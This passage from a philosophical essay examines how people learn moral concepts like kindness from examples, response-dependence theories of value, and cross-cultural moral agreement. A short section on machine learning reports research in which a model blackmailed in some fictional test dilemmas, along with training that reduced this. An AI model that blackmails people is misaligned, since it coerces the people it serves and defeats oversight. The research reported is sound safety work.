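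Gilbert Harman, in *Moral particularism and transduction*, considers whether a learner needs to form even an unconscious generalisation. Transduction means going straight from known cases to a new one. Harman points to results in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data, which show that this can work better than forming a generalisation and then applying it. So a moral judgement reached this way can be reasonable, although it is hard to find out whether people actually make judgements this way. Harman's point supports McDowell better than anything McDowell himself says about teaching, because it shows that a learner can succeed without first divining a formula. It doesn't help anyone who thinks that kind acts are as random as blick streets, since even direct inference relies on similar cases tending to have similar verdicts.

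In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, therefore attacks a different step. He denies that children who learn from examples must rely on similarities that only a believer in principles could accept. If "pattern" means as little as Jackson, Pettit and Smith take it to mean, he seems to be right. They have shown that kind acts aren't a random collection, but not that there are principles of kindness.

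Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have tried to argue from patterns to principles. They allow, as holists do, that a consideration may count in favour of one act and not another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they argue that nobody could reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of considerations mattered, and a finite number of other facts affected them in regular ways. Some critics reply that even wise people aren't as reliable as McKeever and Ridge assume, and that their skill may fail in completely new situations. This reply is sensible, but Ana should be careful about using it, because if skill with *kind* can fail, it may have failed at the father's bedside, even though many families have faced that situation before.

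### Where the pattern might be

Another option is that the pattern is in people's responses, not in the acts. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker may recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why anyone calls them pious. To go on to new cases, she would have to learn what the Chinese onlooker sees in the dancing.

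Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that this doesn't fit the way people argue. People who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't also oppose spectacles. The challenge concerns similarities between the acts, and it would be strange if the acts' own features didn't matter. López de Sa replies that people who argue about values assume they are disposed to value the same things. If so, one of them can point out a similarity between two acts and expect the other to respond to both in the same way.

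That would explain why Ben thinks he can move Ana by reminding her of the husband who burned his wife's letters. But this explanation assumes something about Ana and Ben that their disagreement puts in doubt.

### Five lessons and two patterns

Suppose that Ana has taught Leo about the five cases in the table below, and that he has picked up one of these two patterns:

- **Comfort:** an act is kind if someone does it out of concern for another person and it makes that person feel better or spares them distress.
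- **Openness:** the same, provided that the act doesn't keep from that person anything they need for an important decision.

| Case | Ana's verdict | Comfort | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting with a girl who is crying | Kind | Kind | Kind |
| Giving half his lunch to a boy who forgot his own | Kind | Kind | Kind |
| Laughing at a boy who has fallen over | Not kind | Not kind | Not kind |
| Telling his grandmother that he loves the itchy jumper she knitted, so as not to hurt her | Kind | Kind | Kind |
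| Sharing sweets with a girl only to get a turn on her bicycle | Not kind | Not kind | Not kind |
| The daughter's lie about her father's illness | Not among Leo's lessons | Kind | Not kind |

Both patterns fit everything Leo has learned. Even the white lie about the jumper doesn't separate them, because his grandmother has no important decision to make about it. The father had to decide how to spend his last weeks.

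Ana could add a sixth lesson about burning the letters, which she and Ben agree wasn't kind. The comfort pattern implies that it was kind, so that pattern is wrong. The openness pattern still fits, because the wife needed the letters to decide whether to make peace with her sister. But this doesn't show that Ben is right about the lie, because Leo could have picked up a third pattern, on which comforting someone out of concern is kind unless it cuts them off from another person. That pattern fits all six lessons too, and it implies that the lie was kind, since the lie didn't cut the father off from anyone.

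Leo will hear about thousands of cases as he grows up, and they will rule out many more patterns, though they may never leave only one. No teacher has to worry about the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, because human beings don't find his rule natural. But all three patterns of kindness are natural enough for a sensible child to pick up from an ordinary upbringing, so the human nature that lets Leo go on without guessing in easy cases doesn't single one out here.

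So Ana and Ben could have had the same lessons as children, learned them equally well, and still disagree about the daughter. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument doesn't rule this out. It implies that there is a pattern behind Ana's verdicts and one behind Ben's, but the two patterns could match for thousands of cases and then differ. Or perhaps neither of them had learned anything that settled the matter until it came up.

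### Machines that learn from examples

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, applied Wittgenstein's argument to computers. They wrote that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles, and any rule against that would need interpreting too. They proposed showing machines what to do instead of telling them.

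Developers now train language models largely on examples, so they don't need to write a formula for kindness. But a model can take examples in more than one way, as Leo can. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in how to behave could adopt different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about their intended values.

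Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a model that did something seriously wrong, such as blackmail, in 22% of fictional test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%, but when the examples included more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas, did. Lindsey (2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

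Someone also has to choose the verdicts. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators call the daughter's lie kind. If a developer records only the majority's answer, the model learns that Ben is wrong. If the developer records the split, the model learns that people disagree, but not what to tell a daughter who asks for advice. Kutasov and colleagues used a written standard instead of a vote. They had the model rewrite its advice to fit a constitution, in which the company Anthropic sets out how its models should act and why. The rate of misbehaviour was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. A written standard can make examples more consistent, but its writers then decide the hard cases, and whichever of Ana and Ben they decided against could ask why their verdict should count.

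### Learning to see a case differently

Leo's mother gives him reasons along with her examples, and adults keep teaching one another this way. Ben can try to change Ana's mind by describing the case again. Her friend's father asks which month would be best for his journey, and his daughter, who knows he will be dead by then, has to suggest one. Ana already knew this but may not have thought about what it was like. She can answer with her own description, in which a dying man has something to look forward to, as other people do.

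They can also compare cases. Ben asks why hiding a diagnosis is any different from burning letters. Ana says that the wife could have got her sister back, whereas the truth couldn't have cured the father. Ben says that the truth could have let him say goodbye. The comparison has given Ana something else she has to take into account, though it hasn't proved anything.

Or they can discuss what the concept is for. Ana might say that people want a word for those who make other people's lives easier to bear. Ben might say that people want a word for those who pay attention to others, and that the daughter paid more attention to her father's mood than to him.

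McDowell's account of virtue helps explain what Ana and Ben are doing. In his example, someone misses an enjoyable party to comfort a friend in trouble. She knows the party will be fun, but the fact that stands out for her is that her friend needs comfort. McDowell thinks a person's conception of how to live shows in which facts stand out for them. If she tried to explain her conception by giving examples, her list would have to end in "and so on", which helps only people who have already caught on. Ana and Ben are each trying to get a different fact to stand out for the other.

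In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who does this for herself. She thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes rude and tiresomely childish, though she behaves perfectly towards her and never shows what she thinks. Murdoch supposes that the couple have moved abroad, so any change must be in the mother-in-law's mind. The mother-in-law reflects that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and tells herself, "Let me look again". She gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish.

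Murdoch thinks that the mother-in-law may now see her daughter-in-law justly, which she didn't before, even though she has learned no new facts about the younger woman and has no formula for vulgarity. She hasn't simply decided to be nicer, since she was always perfectly nice to her. If Murdoch is right, a person can improve her grasp of concepts like vulgarity long after learning the words, and without anybody correcting her.

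Murdoch admits that some people would say the mother-in-law was deluding herself, but she stipulates that in this case the mother-in-law was moved by love or justice. Without that stipulation, it would be hard to tell whether she was deluded, because a woman who merely wanted to feel better about her son's marriage could go through the same change and end up wrong about someone who really was rude. The best evidence for the second look is that the mother-in-law suspected herself of particular faults. Snobbery and jealousy would have made her daughter-in-law seem vulgar whatever she was like, so the first verdict was weak evidence about her. Similarly, if Ana found out that Ben's family had once hidden an illness from him and that he was still angry about it, she would have some reason to discount his verdict, although he might still be right.

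This isn't much like ordinary eyesight, because the mother-in-law is looking again at someone who lives abroad, and people often judge acts that nobody has performed yet. In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Smith thinks the metaphor of perception causes trouble for particularists because it can lead them to treat each moral experience in isolation. Ana and Ben, by contrast, see the lie in light of the letters, the goodbye and everything else they have compared it with.

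Descriptions and comparisons like these are reasons, but they work only on someone who can respond to them. A person who felt nothing about the father's plans for his journey would learn nothing from Ben's description of them. Ana does feel something about them, but she still thinks the lie was kind. When she finally says "But don't you see?", she assumes that Ben would respond as she does if he looked properly, but the way they learned the word doesn't guarantee that he would.

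## What does an appeal to shared human response claim?

When Ana says "But don't you see?", she is appealing to a response she expects Ben to share. We can understand this appeal in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The table shows what each implies if most people side with Ben.

| Reading | What shared response does | If ninety out of a hundred people sided with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-making | It makes the verdict true. If the lie was kind, that is because people respond to it in a certain way | Ana would be wrong, if those hundred were the people who counted |
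| Background | It allows people to have the concept of kindness and apply it, but doesn't fix the verdict on any case | Ana could still be right |
| Invitation | It is what Ana hopes for when she asks Ben to agree, and it may not exist | Ana would probably be disappointed, but not thereby mistaken |

The background and invitation readings can both be correct, because the first describes what Ana needs in order to judge at all and the second describes what she is doing when she speaks to Ben. But the truth-making reading contradicts the background reading, because people's responses settle whether the lie was kind on the truth-making reading but not on the background reading.

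### What McDowell meant

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell says that judging a hard case depends on "appreciation of the particular instance". Someone who says "But don't you see?" is trying to get the listener to appreciate the case, and hasn't yet succeeded. Ana wants Ben to appreciate the daughter's lie. She isn't asking him to notice how many people agree with her, so a poll wouldn't answer her question.

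McDowell (1984) rejects the truth-making reading more directly, in an objection to Wright's interpretation of Wittgenstein. On that interpretation, the pattern that a word follows depends on people ratifying its uses, and McDowell thought this made the ordinary idea of objectivity untenable. Applied to kindness, the interpretation would mean that there was no fact about whether the lie was kind until people had judged it.

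McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, also denies that being right guarantees being able to persuade everyone. An argument can be good even if someone can't see that it is, and she may not be to blame for that. He adds that he is defending plain truth, not "truth for us" that might be false for someone else.

McDowell accepts the background reading. Cavell's "whirl of organism" allows people to understand one another's verdicts and proofs, but it doesn't settle which verdicts are correct. The invitation reading fits him only in part. He treats Ana's remark as an appeal that can fail, but he also describes the speaker as convinced that she is right. Ana asserts that the lie was kind and also hopes that Ben will come to agree.

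Not everyone thinks McDowell can avoid the truth-making reading. Patkowski (2014), in *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*, argues that McDowell's account of values ultimately rests on dispositions that people actually have, some shared by the whole species and others found only in particular communities. On her interpretation, moral claims are true or false only within a community's practice.

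McDowell could agree that there would be no moral claims without such a practice and still deny that the practice makes them true. Chess exists only because people play it, but the players can't turn a blunder into a good move by approving of it. The rules of chess determine which moves lose, though, and McDowell thinks kindness has no such rules. He therefore needs to say what settles whether the lie was kind, and Patkowski is right to press him on it.

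### Hume's good judges

The truth-making reading has a precursor in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. *Practical Beauty* (Shortt, 2018) quotes his remark that beauty, "whether moral or natural, is felt, more properly than perceived". Hume added that people who try to fix a standard for beauty are considering a new fact, such as the general taste of mankind.

In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume looked to a much smaller group. He retold a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large cask. One says the wine is good except for a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it, but he tastes iron. Everybody laughs at them until the cask is empty and they find an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

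Hume thought that good critics of art needed the same delicacy, along with good sense, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He called the joint verdict of such critics "the true standard of taste and beauty". Their verdict can differ from the majority's, as that of Sancho's relatives did. Hume also thought that whether a critic had these qualities was a question of fact, which people could argue about like any other.

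If Ana followed Hume, "But don't you see?" would mean something like "good judges would agree with me, and so would you if you were judging well". She and Ben could then examine each other's qualifications as judges, asking whether Ben has ever sat with a dying person, or whether Ana has a reason to excuse people who lie to their parents. These questions are useful, and the two friends can still discuss them after they run out of arguments about the lie itself.

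But no discovery like the key in the cask could settle Ana and Ben's disagreement. The key showed that the wine contained leather and iron, whereas Ana and Ben already agree on every other fact about the lie. The story also makes it uncertain whether Hume accepted the truth-making reading. The key was in the wine before anyone tasted it, which suggests that good judges detect something already there and that their verdict is only the best evidence of it. Yet Hume also denied that beauty was a quality in things themselves, and his interpreters still disagree about whether the critics' verdict makes a work beautiful or only shows that it is.

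Hume's standard also depends on the critics agreeing, and he admitted that they sometimes disagree even when none of them is at fault. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought it pointless to look for a standard for deciding between such preferences. If Ana and Ben are both good judges and still disagree, his standard doesn't settle their disagreement.

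### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) describes a kind of judgement that fits the invitation reading better. A man who enjoys sweet wine from the Canary Islands should say only that it is agreeable to him. But if he calls a building beautiful, he is speaking for everyone. He demands that other people agree, and thinks they lack taste if they don't. He isn't predicting their agreement from the fact that they have usually liked the same buildings as he has.

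But he can't prove that they should. Kant says that if someone reads him a poem and he dislikes it, quoting famous critics and their rules for good poetry won't make him find it beautiful, and neither will a hundred other people's admiration. He has to hear the poem and judge for himself. Unlike Hume, who lets critics set the standard for other people, Kant thinks another person's verdict can at most make someone listen again.

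Kant thinks that people are entitled to make this demand because the pleasure comes from the imagination and the understanding playing freely together, and everyone needs both of these abilities to know anything. A person who calls something beautiful therefore presumes a common sense, by which Kant means a shared capacity for feeling, not everyday good judgement. At one point he leaves open whether people already have this common sense or whether reason only requires them to develop one. If they still have to develop it, someone who calls a building beautiful is appealing to a capacity that people don't yet share.

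Cavell combined Hume's story with Kant's demand in *Aesthetic Problems of Modern Philosophy*, an essay in the 1969 book that McDowell quotes. He wrote that a critic must at some point be ready to say "don't you see, don't you hear, don't you dig?" In his view, getting other people to taste the leather and iron for themselves vindicates a critic, rather than the key at the bottom of the cask. Ana is trying to do something very close to this with Ben.

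Kant wouldn't have treated her verdict this way. He thought moral judgements rested on concepts and principles, so people could argue for them in a way they couldn't argue for judgements of beauty. According to Shortt, later philosophers mainly took from Kant the view that moral judgements are objective and judgements of beauty subjective, and that they should study the two separately.

Ana can demand agreement without proof, as Kant's lover of buildings does, but she can't justify the demand in the same way, because her verdict on the lie isn't a pleasure that comes from the free play of imagination and understanding. She and Ben have agreed about nearly every other case of kindness, but this only gives her a reason to *expect* his agreement. To think that he *ought* to agree, she has to think that something about the lie calls for it.

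### Two formulas

Philosophers now usually discuss these questions using formulas. The topic is called response-dependence, meaning that a concept or property depends on how some group of people respond under some conditions. Croom quotes Mark Johnston, who in 1989 applied the term to concepts that can't be separated from concepts of our responses. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, prefers to apply it to properties, and takes response-dependent properties to be dispositions that involve human beings.

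Let C be an evaluative concept and R a response. The two main formulas are:

- **The dispositional formula:** x is C if and only if suitable people would respond to x with R in suitable conditions.
- **The merit formula:** x is C if and only if x merits R.

For *kind*, R might be the warm approval people feel towards someone who has been good to another person. According to the dispositional formula, the lie was kind if suitable people would feel warm approval on learning about it in suitable conditions. According to the merit formula, it was kind if it deserved warm approval, whatever anyone would feel.

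The two formulas agree about every case if "suitable people" means those who respond to things as they deserve. They can disagree if the phrase means something easier to check, such as people who are sober, calm and well informed. A group of such people might share a prejudice and feel warmly towards something that didn't deserve it.

Something can merit a response without anyone having a duty to respond that way. A joke told at a funeral can merit amusement even though it would be wrong to laugh. Patkowski cites the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who explains that a response is fitting if there are good reasons to feel it towards its object. These reasons have to be of the right kind. If a tyrant threatens to shoot a hostage unless people admire him, they have a good reason to admire him, but he still doesn't merit admiration. Similarly, Ben's friendship with Ana might give him a reason to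 approve of the lie whether or not it was kind.

### The comparison with colour

McDowell's best-known explanation of how values depend on responses compares values to colours. He was answering the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral judgements are sincere attempts to describe the world but are all false. Mackie thought they could be true only if some things had a built-in demand to be pursued, and that such a property would be too "queer" to exist.

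McDowell thought Mackie was wrong to assume that real values would have to be like primary qualities such as shape, which a thing has regardless of how anyone perceives it (Wojtanowska, 2016, *John McDowell's theory of moral sensibility*). In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell proposed that values were more like secondary qualities such as colour. For a tomato to be red is for it to be the kind of thing that looks red to people in certain conditions, so nobody could explain what redness is without mentioning how things look. The tomato is still really red, and someone who sees it under a green lamp and calls it black is mistaken.

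McDowell concluded that values, like colours, depend on human sensibility but are not illusions. He and the English philosopher David Wiggins are the leading defenders of this position, called sensibility theory. It holds that values are real features that only beings with certain responses can detect.

McDowell himself pointed out that a red tomato merely causes people to see red, whereas a kind act merits approval. It would make no sense to ask whether the tomato deserves to look red. He explained the difference with the example of fear. Adrenaline in the blood may help explain why a man is afraid of a snarling dog, but to make sense of his fear, one has to see the dog as dangerous, as something that merits fear. If he learns that the dog is chained up and has no teeth, he may still be frightened, but he will probably think he has no reason to be.

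The difference matters because of an objection in Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. Anyone can change a thing's colour by painting it. If values depended on responses in the same way, we should be able to change a thing's value by intervening between it and the people who respond to it. Suppose the daughter has an eloquent brother, and everyone who hears his account of the lie approves of the lie. He hasn't made it any kinder, even if no one will ever hear about it from anybody else.

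A defender of the dispositional formula could plausibly say that listening to the brother isn't a suitable condition for judging the lie. But looking at a painted door is a suitable condition for judging its colour, so this reply gives up part of the comparison with colour. The merit formula handles the brother more easily, because the lie may not merit the approval he has won for it by eloquence. McDowell can therefore use the idea of merit to answer Millgram without relying on the comparison with colour.

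### What if human responses changed?

The dispositional formula also leaves open which responses count when we judge an imagined situation. Suppose that a drug in the water supply made everyone enjoy cruelty and feel warm approval when they saw it. A flexible version of the formula uses the responses people would have in that situation, so cruelty would become kind. A rigid version uses the responses people actually have, so cruelty would still be cruel, and the drug would only have stopped people from noticing. Most people would find the rigid verdict more sensible, just as they would think that tomatoes would stay red if everyone went colour-blind.

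López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell can't both answer Mackie and defend the reality of values. The rigid version keeps values fixed when people change, but people who had taken the drug would no longer want what was valuable. The connection between value and desire would then depend on how people happen to be, whereas Mackie was attacking a much tighter one. The flexible version keeps value and desire connected, but only by letting values change whenever people do.

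McDowell chooses the rigid version, and his reply is convincing. Mackie was attacking the idea that values would move anyone who recognised them, apart from cases such as weakness of will. He wasn't attacking the idea that they would move even people who couldn't recognise them, which McDowell calls crazy. People who had taken the drug couldn't recognise kindness, so their indifference to it wouldn't break the connection between recognising a value and being moved by it.

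McDowell adds that "people as they actually are" mustn't imply that people already have everything right, because their understanding of values is still "a work in progress". This is another reason not to attribute the truth-making reading to him, since people would have much less to find out if their current responses settled which acts were kind.

### Are things kind because people respond to them?

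In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them. One can ask the same about kindness. On the truth-making reading, acts are kind because people respond to them in a certain way. Someone who thinks that values don't depend on human beings will say that people respond in that way because the acts are kind. Neither "if and only if" formula answers the question by itself, since it doesn't specify which side explains the other.

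Wiggins answered that both can be true. His example in *Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life* (1976) was a red pillar box. People see it as red because it is red, but things painted like that count as red only because there are creatures whose eyes lead them to group such things together. These claims are compatible because the first explains why somebody sees this pillar box as red, while the second explains why there is a category of red things for it to belong to.

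Ana can say much the same about the lie. She approves of it because it was kind, but people have a concept of kindness only because they care about how others treat them and feel warmth towards those who treat them well. On the background reading, this general warmth explains why people can call any act kind. It doesn't follow that their warmth towards this lie would make it kind.

Wiggins (1987), in *A Sensible Subjectivism?*, wanted a subjectivist theory that didn't lead to extreme relativism. He proposed that properties and responses come in pairs, such as the funny and amusement, or the shameful and shame, and that neither member of a pair comes first. People begin by laughing at some of the same things, then start to talk about them. They compare jokes and decide that some aren't funny after all, and they become able to enjoy things that once meant nothing to them, such as irony. Their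 amusement and their idea of what is funny change together, and each comes to suit the other better.

Something like this may have happened with telling patients the truth. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Better treatments and new ideas about patients' rights explain some of the change, but doctors may also have come to see frankness as kind. On Wiggins's theory, this could be progress and not just a change of fashion. The theory doesn't show whether the process has gone far enough to settle what the daughter should have done, or even whether people will always refine their responses in the same direction.

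McDowell (1987), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, supports Wiggins by examining the view that the response comes first. Someone who holds this view might say that jokes only seem funny because people project a response onto them. That response has to be amusement rather than an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh when they are embarrassed. But it is hard to say what amusement is without saying that it involves finding something funny. McDowell therefore thinks of the response and the property as siblings, with neither coming before the other.

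This argument shows that people can't fully describe amusement without the idea of the funny, but amusement might still have come before that idea historically, or explain why people talk about funniness. Babies laugh at peekaboo long before they have any idea of what makes something funny. So a philosopher who gives priority to responses can still defend some version of her view, although she will struggle to explain more sophisticated responses, like enjoying irony or approving of something *as* kind rather than as brave or honest.

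Another way to upset the balance between properties and responses is to identify the property with the features that prompt the response, for example by saying that redness just is the way a tomato's surface reflects light. In "On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties" (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2024), Spencer Smith argues against identifying response-dependent properties with their grounds, which are the features that give a thing the property.

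The distinction between kindness and its grounds is worth keeping because the grounds vary. Sitting with the crying girl was kind because she was lonely and wanted company, and giving away half a lunch was kind because a boy was hungry. If kindness were the same thing as its grounds, it would be a different thing in each case, or else a long list of all such features. If evaluative concepts are shapeless, nothing non-evaluative would unify that list. The distinction also lets Ben accept that the lie spared the father fear, which is the ground Ana cites, and still deny without contradiction that it was kind.

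### Is the merit formula circular?

The most common complaint about the merit formula is that "merits" is itself an evaluative word. Someone who doesn't know which acts are kind won't be helped by hearing that kind acts are the ones that merit warm approval. The dispositional formula has the same problem with "suitable". If suitable people are those who can tell what is kind, then an act is kind if and only if people who can tell what is kind would find it so. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone work out which acts are kind. If suitable people need only be sober and well informed, the formula has definite content but may be false.

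Patkowski reports that Crispin Wright objected to the comparison with colour. We can describe good conditions for judging colours, such as daylight and normal eyesight, without first deciding which things are red. Wright argued that we could not do the same for moral judgement, because any description of a good judge would either be trivial or assume that we already knew which things had the value in question.

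Wiggins admitted that his account was circular but denied that this was a fault. He wanted to explain the concept of value "by displaying its actual involvement with the sentiments", not to define it in other terms, and he thought that nobody would properly understand value without this detour. The colour formula is also circular, since it explains being red in terms of looking red, but we still learn from it that redness is tied to how things look in a way that squareness isn't.

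This is a good reply, but whether it works for *kind* depends on what the response is. Patkowski sums up McDowell's view as roughly that x is P if and only if x merits being judged P. That holds for almost any predicate. A number is even if and only if it merits being judged even, and this doesn't make evenness depend on human feelings. The formula is informative about kindness in particular only if the response is more than the judgement that an act is kind.

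Wojtanowska gives reason to doubt that McDowell's account includes a response distinct from the judgement itself. She notes that he rarely mentions feelings, and that by moral sensibility he means the ability to recognise what a situation requires. If the response to a kind act is just to recognise that it is kind, then explaining kindness in terms of that response is too circular to be informative. McDowell could answer that recognising a requirement of kindness differs from recognising that a number is even, because it moves people to act. He could also follow Wiggins and include feelings such as warm approval in the response.

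The merit formula is circular when the response it names is warm approval, but it isn't empty, because it has an implication that can be disputed. It implies that someone who had never felt anything like warm approval couldn't fully understand what kindness was. Hare, who gave the example of a hard-bitten observer of kindness, would have denied this.

But the formula can't help Ana persuade Ben. She thinks the lie merits warm approval and he thinks it doesn't, so they disagree about merit just as they disagreed about kindness. McDowell and Wiggins never offered the formula as a test, and its inability to settle the disagreement is no objection to it as an explanation. But people who have used all their other arguments can't expect the appeal to shared response to supply another.

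The merit formula also doesn't show that anything is kind. An astrologer could say that a day is auspicious if and only if it merits a certain kind of hope. That would be a fair account of what astrologers mean, even though no day is auspicious. Mackie could likewise accept the formula as a correct account of what people mean by their moral judgements and still think that nothing merits anything. McDowell's comparison with colour is a good answer if Mackie objects only that values depend on human sensibility. But if Mackie doubts that one response can be more deserved than another, McDowell has to show him cases in which it is, such as the man who learns that the dog has no teeth. Similarly, to show Ben that the lie merits approval, Ana has to go back to what the daughter did for her father.

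## How widely are evaluative responses shared, and what follows when they are not?

Ana has some reason to expect Ben to respond to the lie as she does. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied whether she could expect the same of people in general. They have found wide agreement about which things are good, but much less about what to do when good things conflict.

### What people in different societies share

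Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for societies that disapproved of ordinary cooperation. They chose seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies, including the Maasai and the Highland Scots, and found 962 cases where the records showed whether people thought one of these behaviours good or bad. In 961 of those cases, people thought it good. The exception was in Chuuk, in the Pacific, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. But seven other passages about Chuuk showed people approving of respect for property.

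This is good evidence against the idea that people could value anything at all. But some of the agreement was easy to find, because the coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" as approval, and ethnographers are unlikely to call an act brave if everyone despises it. The coders found evidence on the division of disputed resources in only 9 of the 60 societies.

The coders' examples of helping family included caring for a frail relative, so most of these societies would presumably agree with Ana and Ben that the daughter was right to look after her father. Telling the truth wasn't among the seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how people resolved conflicts between values, though they had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse. Ana and Ben disagree about a conflict of this kind.

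Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked roughly 70,000 website visitors what a man should do in three versions of the trolley problem. In each, he can save five people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die. In the first, he can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a worker. In the second, he can divert it onto a track where a worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. In the third, he can push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Average support for the sacrifice across countries was 81% in the first case, 72% in the second and 51% in the third. Support followed this order in all 42 countries, but its level varied considerably.

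The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people in each country think. The order may also be the same everywhere partly because similar people took part everywhere. Still, the results illustrate how people can rank cases in the same order but set different thresholds. Ana and Ben might agree that sitting with the crying girl was kinder than the lie, and that the lie was kinder than burning the letters, but disagree about whether the lie counted as kind.

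People's answers may also differ more than their responses do. Awad and colleagues found less support for sacrifice in countries where people find it hard to make new friends, and suggest that people there avoid opinions that would make them seem untrustworthy. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act in such cases, and how many people out of 100 would find acting acceptable. In both groups, participants' estimates of how many others would find acting acceptable were higher than their own likelihood of acting, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants paid more attention to what others would think. If Ben had been afraid of losing Ana's friendship, he might have told her that the lie was kind, and she would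 not have learned how he saw it.

Ana's case for the lie depends partly on the daughter's love for her father, but people don't always give motives the weight she does. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small traditional ones. In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or the person had a motive for it, while in others it was an accident or the person had a motive against it. Overall, the odds of a judgement one step harsher were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or the person had a motive for it. The difference was largest in the two Western societies, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba and on Yasawa, in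 the Pacific, intention or motive had no significant overall effect.

Excuses were also only partly shared. In every society, people were more lenient towards someone who struck another person in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire, but insanity and honest mistakes counted as excuses only in some. Barrett and colleagues asked about badness, punishment and reputation, so someone who ignored motives in those answers might still consider them when deciding whether an act was kind. But Ana can't assume everyone will give the daughter's love as much weight as she does.

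### Do people mean the same by their words?

Trolley cases test thin judgements about what someone should do. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) came closer to thick concepts in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. It covered 15 kinds of behaviour, such as kissing, arguing and eating, in ten situations, such as a funeral, a library and a bus. As well as rating how appropriate the behaviour was, some participants said what someone who disapproved of it would see as the main problem. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense.

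The researchers then compared societies that put care and liberty first with societies that gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups had similar ideas about which behaviour was vulgar or inconsiderate, and in which situations, but they differed over how much it mattered. The societies that put care and liberty first were more accepting of vulgar behaviour and less accepting of behaviour that was inconsiderate in a particular situation.

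This suggests that people with very different values can share much of their understanding of a thick concept. But the participants, more than half of them students, were saying what *someone who disapproved* would object to. A man can know that his grandmother would call kissing on a bus vulgar without thinking it vulgar himself. Eriksson and colleagues' results therefore don't show how often people would disagree if they used the word to make their own judgements.

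People may also mean different things by the same word without noticing. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about politicians. When the researchers repeated a question, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. But two people picked at random agreed on only about half the questions. The researchers used a statistical model that groups people who answer alike, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

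People were also poor at guessing how many others agreed with them. They usually guessed about two-thirds, even when hardly anyone had given the same answer. Ana may be making the same mistake when she assumes most people would side with her about the lie.

Ana and Ben may still have the same concept of kindness. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still pick out the same birds as penguins. In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether particular adjectives applied to the animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They sometimes agreed about evaluative words too. Most said that Donald Trump is not humble, though they were divided over whether he is interesting. Agreement seems to depend on the case as well as the kind of word. Marti and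 colleagues cite earlier research in which people agreed about typical cups and bowls but disagreed more about odd ones.

### Agreement about telling the dying

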